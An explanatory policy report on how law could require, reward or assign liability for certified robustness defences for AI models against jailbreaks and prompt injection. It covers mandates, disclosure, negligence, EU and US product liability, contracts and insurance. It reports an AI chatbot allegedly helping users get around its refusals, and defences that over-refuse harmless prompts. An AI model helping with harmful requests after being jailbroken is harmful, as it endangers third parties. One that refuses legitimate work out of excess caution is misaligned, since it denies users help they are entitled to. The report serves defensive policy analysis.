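A standard becomes binding when a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract. A binding rule could require a particular method, a minimum result or the publication of results.

### Requiring a particular method

A regulator could require companies to use randomized smoothing. Companies would know exactly what to install, and inspectors could check compliance by reading the code and logs.

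The easiest way for a company to get around such a rule is to add almost no noise. An image system that uses a noise level of 0.001 and 100 copies can certify a radius of at most 0.0015, even if all the copies agree. That is less than one brightness step in a single pixel. The company would comply with hardly any change in the system's accuracy and hardly any added protection against attacks. To prevent this, the regulator would have to specify the noise level and the number of copies, and the right values differ from one task to another.

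By then a better method may exist. If a law had prescribed Anthropic's first classifiers, it would have banned the far cheaper design that replaced them about a year later. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, which promotes independent verification, similarly argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and freezing them won't work. He prefers competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

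The rule would also raise costs for companies that nobody attacks, such as the factory that photographs its own parts. The fixed costs would hurt small firms most. The $500,000 assumed for engineering in the earlier bank example comes to 5 cents per document for a bank that checks 10 million a year, and $50 per document for a firm that checks 10,000. Computing costs matter less because they grow with use.

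The rule would not stop jailbreaks of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer can supply smoothing code with the model, but a person who wants harmful answers will run the model without it. The rule would have to apply to the deployer, and it would help only when the attacker is someone else, as in prompt injection.

### Requiring a minimum certified accuracy

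A regulator could instead require a result and let companies choose how to reach it, which would reward better methods. For example, it could require image systems to certify at least 50% of test photographs at a radius of 1. On the ImageNet figures given earlier, the 2019 network would fail with 37%, while the two diffusion-based systems from 2022 would pass with 54.3% and 67.0%.

Choosing the number is difficult. At a radius of 2, the best of those three systems certifies 42.2%, so the same 50% minimum would exclude all of them. Even at a radius of 1, honest users get worse results, because the one-step system makes twice as many errors on unaltered photographs as its classifier does without a defense. The regulator would therefore also need to set a minimum accuracy on unaltered photographs.

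A useless system can meet a minimum for certified accuracy if one answer is much more common than the others. If 2% of documents are forged, a classifier that accepts every document has a certified accuracy of 98% at any radius and never catches a forgery. A harmful-request detector that flags everything would get a perfect score on a test made up of harmful requests. Setting a separate minimum for each class would rule out both systems.

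Companies could also choose convenient test inputs. Repeating each harmful request five times within a prompt, as Chen and colleagues did, makes the average radius about six times as large without improving the detector. The regulator should select the inputs itself and keep them secret until the test. It also has to specify the kind of alteration, how to measure it and, for pictures, the resolution.

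Repeated attempts are another loophole. A system with a true certified accuracy of 47% has about a 10% chance of reaching a 50% minimum on a random sample of 500 inputs. If the company can try ten times on fresh samples and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 64%. The rule should count every attempt, or require the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the minimum.

Even a test conducted honestly doesn't prove that customers get the tested system. A company could certify a smoothed model in the laboratory and then answer each user's query with a single run of the base model to save money. To detect this, inspectors would need access to the live service and its computing records.

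Small firms could afford the testing, but might struggle to build a system that passes. Certifying 1,000 photographs at 110 seconds each takes about 31 hours on one graphics card, or $61 at $2 an hour. Measuring false refusals for a certified text detector would cost more, about $9,000 to run 3,000 harmless prompts with 100,000 copies each at the price assumed for the monthly bill.

A small firm could in principle reuse a tested combination of public models, such as the denoiser and classifier in the 2022 one-step system. If the firm fine-tuned the model or changed its settings, the certificates would no longer apply and the firm would have to test again. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this testing for every modified version.

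Lawmakers often exempt small firms by setting a revenue threshold. The state laws set it at $500 million for most duties, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes an earlier federal draft that covered developers with more than $50 million in revenue. Such a threshold leaves a gap for jailbreaks, because an attacker can use an exempt company's model. A recruitment tool poses the same risk to an applicant whatever its seller's revenue, so it is better to base exemptions on how a system is used.

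### Requiring disclosure of the radius and its costs

The least intrusive rule would require companies to publish what their defense guarantees and what it costs honest users. The form could build on the common label described earlier, which states the kind of alteration, the certified accuracy at fixed radii and the false-refusal rate on real traffic. It should also ask for:

- certified accuracy for each class
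- accuracy on unaltered inputs, with and without the defense
- false refusals on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects
- the extra computation and delay per request
- the share of live decisions that carry a certificate

This would help with the problem Akerlof described, since buyers could tell working defenses from imitations. It would also fill a gap in the EU's rules, under which buyers see only the defended system's accuracy. A company for which certificates make no sense could write "none" and continue as before.

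Companies would try to make their entries look good. They might report the average radius, which can be high even for a useless classifier, or pair the accuracy from a light setting with the radius from a heavy one. They could also weaken the undefended version used for comparison, so that the defense appears to reduce performance less. The form should require the same configuration in every row and let an auditor rerun the tests.

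Even an accurately completed form can mislead buyers. Anthropic's classifiers have no certified radius, yet they can catch paraphrased requests that a two-token certificate doesn't cover. A buyer who saw only "none" for the classifiers and "two tokens" for a certified defense might choose the weaker protection, so the form also needs the results of attack tests.

The provider would pay for the measurements and might pass the expense on. Testing would cost several thousand dollars per configuration, which would burden a small firm more than a large one, but far less than having to install the defense would. The developer of an open-weight model could publish figures for a recommended setup, and deployers who changed nothing could reuse those figures. Anyone could also rerun the tests, which is harder with a closed model.

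Disclosure works best when the buyer is also the likely victim. A recruiter who learns that a system has no protection against hidden instructions can choose another one. Disclosure does much less against jailbreaks, which mostly harm people other than the buyer.

Of the three rules, disclosure is the easiest to justify now. Article 15 already requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy and robustness, and that work could produce a common form. A minimum certified accuracy makes sense in narrower cases, such as a document scanner whose attackers make faint changes to photographs. Regulators would first need to see enough published results to choose a number that working systems can meet. A regulator that wants fewer jailbreaks of a public chatbot would do better to test how often attacks succeed, whatever defense the provider uses.

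## Working out when liability would make a provider pay

No law yet requires a provable defense, but a provider that leaves one out may have to compensate people injured in an attack. That risk gives the provider a reason to consider harm to strangers, which it could otherwise ignore. The strength of that reason depends on what the injured person has to prove. In a negligence claim, they must show that the provider took too little care. In a product liability claim, they must show that the product was defective, and it may not matter how careful the provider was.

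### Negligence and the cost of a precaution

US courts often explain negligence with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A company should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. If the precaution would prevent only part of the harm, only that part counts.

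The service from the monthly bill handles a million requests a month. Suppose that each year there is a 2% chance that someone adds a short string to a request, gets past the existing safeguards and causes $10 million in injuries. The expected harm is then $200,000 a year. The table compares two defenses, assuming that each false refusal or spoiled answer costs a user 10 cents.

| Dollars a year | Certified detector | Smoothed answering model |
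|---|---|---|
| Computation | 7,560 | 216,000 |
| Engineering | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Losses to honest users | 600 | 360,000 |
| **Total burden** | **58,160** | **626,000** |
| Expected harm prevented | 184,000 | at most 200,000 |

The detector is erase-and-check, used against strings of up to 20 tokens. It flags 92% of harmful requests and refuses 0.05% of harmless ones. The smoothed model takes a vote over ten full answers. It spoils 30% of answers, about the loss SmoothLLM caused for Qwen2.5 on the instruction-following test.

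On these figures, a provider would be negligent if it left out the detector but not if it left out the smoothed model. The smoothed model would fail the test even if computation were free, because the losses to honest users exceed the harm it prevents. Those losses count as part of the burden because a precaution that makes a product less useful leaves the people who rely on it worse off.

The result also depends on the false refusal rate, and the assumed 0.05% is optimistic for a certified detector. At 3%, the burden rises to about $94,000 and the detector still passes, but it fails if the rate exceeds about 10.5%.

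The answer also depends on the provider's existing safeguards. If better classifiers cut the chance of a successful attack from 2% to 0.2%, the detector would prevent only $18,400 of harm a year, so the provider would have no duty to add it.

Juries don't calculate this precisely, and they may ask what other companies do. Commercial language models apparently don't use certified defenses, which helps a defendant but doesn't rule out liability. In 1932, Hand held the owners of two tugboats responsible because the boats lacked working radios, although few tugs had them at the time.

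### A published defense as an alternative design

US law on defective designs uses similar reasoning. In many states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a feasible change that would have reduced the danger at an acceptable cost. The alternative doesn't have to be on sale, so a claimant could point to erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues published in 2023.

The provider could reply that erase-and-check refused nearly half of the harmless prompts in one test, or that a certificate for two replaced tokens wouldn't have covered the attack. It could also argue that the alternative creates new dangers. SmoothLLM, for example, made two models more likely to help with openly harmful requests.

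Claimants would usually do better to propose uncertified classifiers like Anthropic's, which are cheaper and cover more kinds of attack. Design-defect law therefore gives providers a reason to adopt whichever safeguard works best against real attacks, with or without a proof.

Some claims don't require proof of an alternative design. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. California, where they sued, accepts that test for some products. Under the state's second test, once the claimant shows that a design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A provider would then need its own measurements of false refusals and lost performance to explain why it rejected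 a defense.

US courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another case about a teenager's suicide, a federal court in Florida let a design-defect claim proceed in May 2025. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025), the court treated the app as a product where the alleged defect lay in its design rather than in the ideas it expressed. In *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), Arnold & Porter reads the ruling more narrowly, as leaving the question open. The parties settled before the court ruled on the merits. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If other courts follow the distinction in *Garcia*, a missing input filter would probably count as part of the design.

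### Product liability in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, even when customers use it over the internet, and the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive does not treat information as a product, so a provider might still argue that the harm came from the content of an answer rather than from the software.

The directive applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. A correction moved the start date up from December 10, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Products already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update can bring them under the new ones.

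A manufacturer is liable, even if it wasn't careless, when its product is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or than the law requires. Judges have to consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and a vulnerability to attack can make a product defective. When it does, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the attacker. But a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a rival's certificate wouldn't be enough to win a case. The claimant would have to show that people were entitled to expect protection against that kind of attack.

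The directive lets people, but not companies, claim compensation for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damaged property and lost personal data. Purely financial losses and discrimination don't qualify on their own. A recruiter misled by a hidden instruction in a CV, a rejected applicant and a defrauded bank would have to rely on other laws or on their contracts.

The rules on evidence help claimants. Someone with a plausible case can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include its robustness tests. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act's robustness and cybersecurity rules could count as such rules once they apply. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only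 has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions, and a sound certificate could help, for example by proving that the alteration a claimant blames could not have changed the system's decision. Internal tests that found a weakness would help the claimant.

A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced knowledge accessible while it controlled the product. This defense is unlikely to work for attacks that add a string to a prompt, because researchers have described them publicly since 2023. It also doesn't excuse a discoverable defect on the grounds that every known remedy was too expensive. The lack of an affordable remedy might still affect how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

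EU countries may exclude this defense under certain conditions. Finland will continue to exclude it, according to Reed Smith, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetic engineering products.

The directive requires each country to write the rules into its own law by December 9, and many were late. Reed Smith's count, published less than four months before the deadline, found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) notes in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally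 can't sue a private company under the directive itself and has to use existing national law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

### Whether the defense would have prevented the harm

The claimant has to show that the missing defense would probably have stopped the attack, because a company doesn't owe damages for leaving out a defense that would have made no difference. This is easiest to show if the attack lay inside the radius the defense certifies.

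Suppose the missing defense is erase-and-check against strings of up to 20 tokens, and the chat logs contain a harmful request followed by an 18-token string. An expert can delete the string and run the detector on the request alone. If the detector flags it, the defense would certainly have blocked the full prompt, because the request alone is one of the 21 versions it would have checked.

If the string was 25 tokens long, the certificate doesn't apply, but the defense might still have worked. To find out, the expert would have to run the whole defended system on the actual prompt. With a smoothed detector, the result can vary from run to run, so the expert would also have to estimate how often the detector blocks the prompt.

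If the attacker paraphrased the request or spread the task over many messages, the missing certificate is irrelevant, and the claimant needs evidence that another safeguard would have worked.

Without complete logs, the claimant has to rely on probabilities, and US civil courts generally require a probability above 50%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the attack was a short added string and a 92% chance that the detector would have flagged the original request. The defense would then have had a 74% chance of blocking the attack. The provider may argue that the attacker would have tried again with a paraphrase. If the paraphrase had a 40% chance of succeeding, the chance that the defense would have prevented the harm falls to 44%, and the claim fails.

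Claimants therefore need the chat logs, and courts can order providers to hand them over. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to give an alleged stalker's logs to the woman suing the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

### Court cases and bills

The prominent lawsuits so far concern ordinary conversations, not prompts with added gibberish. The largest group is in San Francisco, where a February 2026 Superior Court order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, brought together twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*.

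In *Raine*, the parents allege that their son got around ChatGPT's refusals by presenting his questions as research for fiction, and that the chatbot gave him the idea. OpenAI has replied that he broke its terms of use, which forbid bypassing its safeguards. He used plain language, so a certificate covering changes to a few tokens would not have helped.

Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco in October and expect them to join the group. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and they also point out that some of its guardrails are easy to get around. A provider that advertised a "certified" chatbot without explaining how small the radius is could face a similar accusation.

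Other cases concern violence against third parties:

- In April, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).
- OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. As Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports, it argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.
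- A suit from November alleges that ChatGPT helped a woman in North Carolina plan her husband's murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*.

None of these cases appears to have produced a final ruling on whether a provider must pay when someone gets past its safeguards.

The AI LEAD Act, which US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would make the rules clearer by treating AI systems as products and allowing people to sue over defective designs in federal court. A California law in force since January 2026 already prevents companies from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and whether the harm was foreseeable.

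The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in the European Parliament in which Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules and center-right members argued that the AI Act was enough. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

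### Contracts that move the loss to deployers

Contracts between businesses often decide who bears a loss. Software suppliers commonly limit their liability to the fees a customer paid over the previous year and ask the customer to cover claims arising from its own use of the software. If a deployer pays $24,000 a year for a model and an attack costs it $500,000, the deployer would bear at least $476,000 of the loss under such a limit. The provider would then have little reason to pay for a defense that mostly protects its business customers.

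The same limit can undermine a seller's warranty on a certificate, so the buyer should check that it doesn't apply to the warranty. The contract should also require the seller to keep logs and to report any change to the model, the noise level or the number of copies.

A contract can't take away the rights of someone who didn't sign it. The EU directive also forbids companies to limit their liability to an injured person by contract. If a deployer builds a defective model into its own product, the victim can claim the full amount from either the deployer or the model's provider. The two companies can still agree on how to divide the loss. A small software firm that supplies a certified detector can ask the company that builds it into a product to give up its right to reclaim damages from the firm.

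### What insurers cover and require

Insurance can weaken the incentive to prevent harm, unless the insurer charges less for safer systems or requires particular safeguards. Some insurers prefer not to cover the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. A company whose general liability policy includes one may have to buy separate cover or use its own money to pay for an injury linked to its chatbot. Reed Smith advises companies to check whether their policies cover the wider range of damage in the EU directive, including lost data and psychological injury.

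Specialist insurers impose security conditions. AIUC, a start-up that insures AI agents, uses its own standard to audit them, which requires outside testing of their resistance to adversarial inputs. A company can meet that requirement without a robustness certificate.

Insurers have published little about prices, but an example shows when a discount would pay for a defense. Suppose an insurer expects to pay $50,000 a year for attacks that add short strings to prompts. If it needs 40% of each premium for expenses and profit, it would charge about $83,000 for this risk. If it trusted the detector to prevent 92% of the payments, it could reduce the price by about $77,000, more than the $57,560 the provider would spend on computation and engineering. But an insurer that doesn't know how many attacks fall within the radius might offer only a 10% discount, or about $8,300, which would not cover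 the provider's spending.

### How much of the harm reaches the provider

The main argument for liability is its flexibility. Courts can judge after an attack whether a particular precaution would have been worthwhile, instead of choosing a radius or noise level for every company in advance. A factory that photographs its own parts pays nothing if nobody gets hurt, and a chatbot provider can choose whichever safeguard prevents harm at the lowest cost. The standard also rises as defenses improve. In the negligence example, a smoothed model that prevented all the harm would become a required precaution if its burden fell below $200,000 a year.

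However, this works only if providers pay for enough of the harm they could have prevented. In the example, the detector prevents $184,000 of expected harm and costs the provider $57,560. An uninsured provider that cares only about damages would install it if victims recovered at least 31% of their losses. If victims trace only half of the harm to the chatbot and recover damages for half of that, the detector would save the provider an expected $46,000 in damages, which is less than it costs, so the provider would leave it out. If easier rules of proof raised the recovery rate for traced harm from 50% to 70%, the saving would be $64,400 and the provider would install the detector.

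Victims have a harder time recovering damages when an attacker is involved. US courts may hold that the attacker's deliberate crime caused the harm rather than the provider's carelessness, especially if the provider couldn't have foreseen the crime. Even if the attacker is identified, they may have no money to pay damages. Someone injured by a homemade explosive may never learn that a chatbot supplied the instructions, and the injury may happen years after the conversation, when the logs no longer exist.

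Courts could make up for missed cases by awarding more than the actual loss. If victims recovered damages for only a quarter of the harm, awards would have to be four times the actual loss for the provider to pay for all the harm. US courts can award punitive damages, but they generally reserve them for especially bad conduct and don't calculate them this way.

Liability also does little to prevent harm larger than a company can pay for. Suppose a provider with $5 billion in assets has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the provider can lose only what it owns, so its expected payment is at most $5 million a year. A defense that costs $20 million a year and prevents all of the harm would be well worth it for society, but liability alone would not make the provider buy it.
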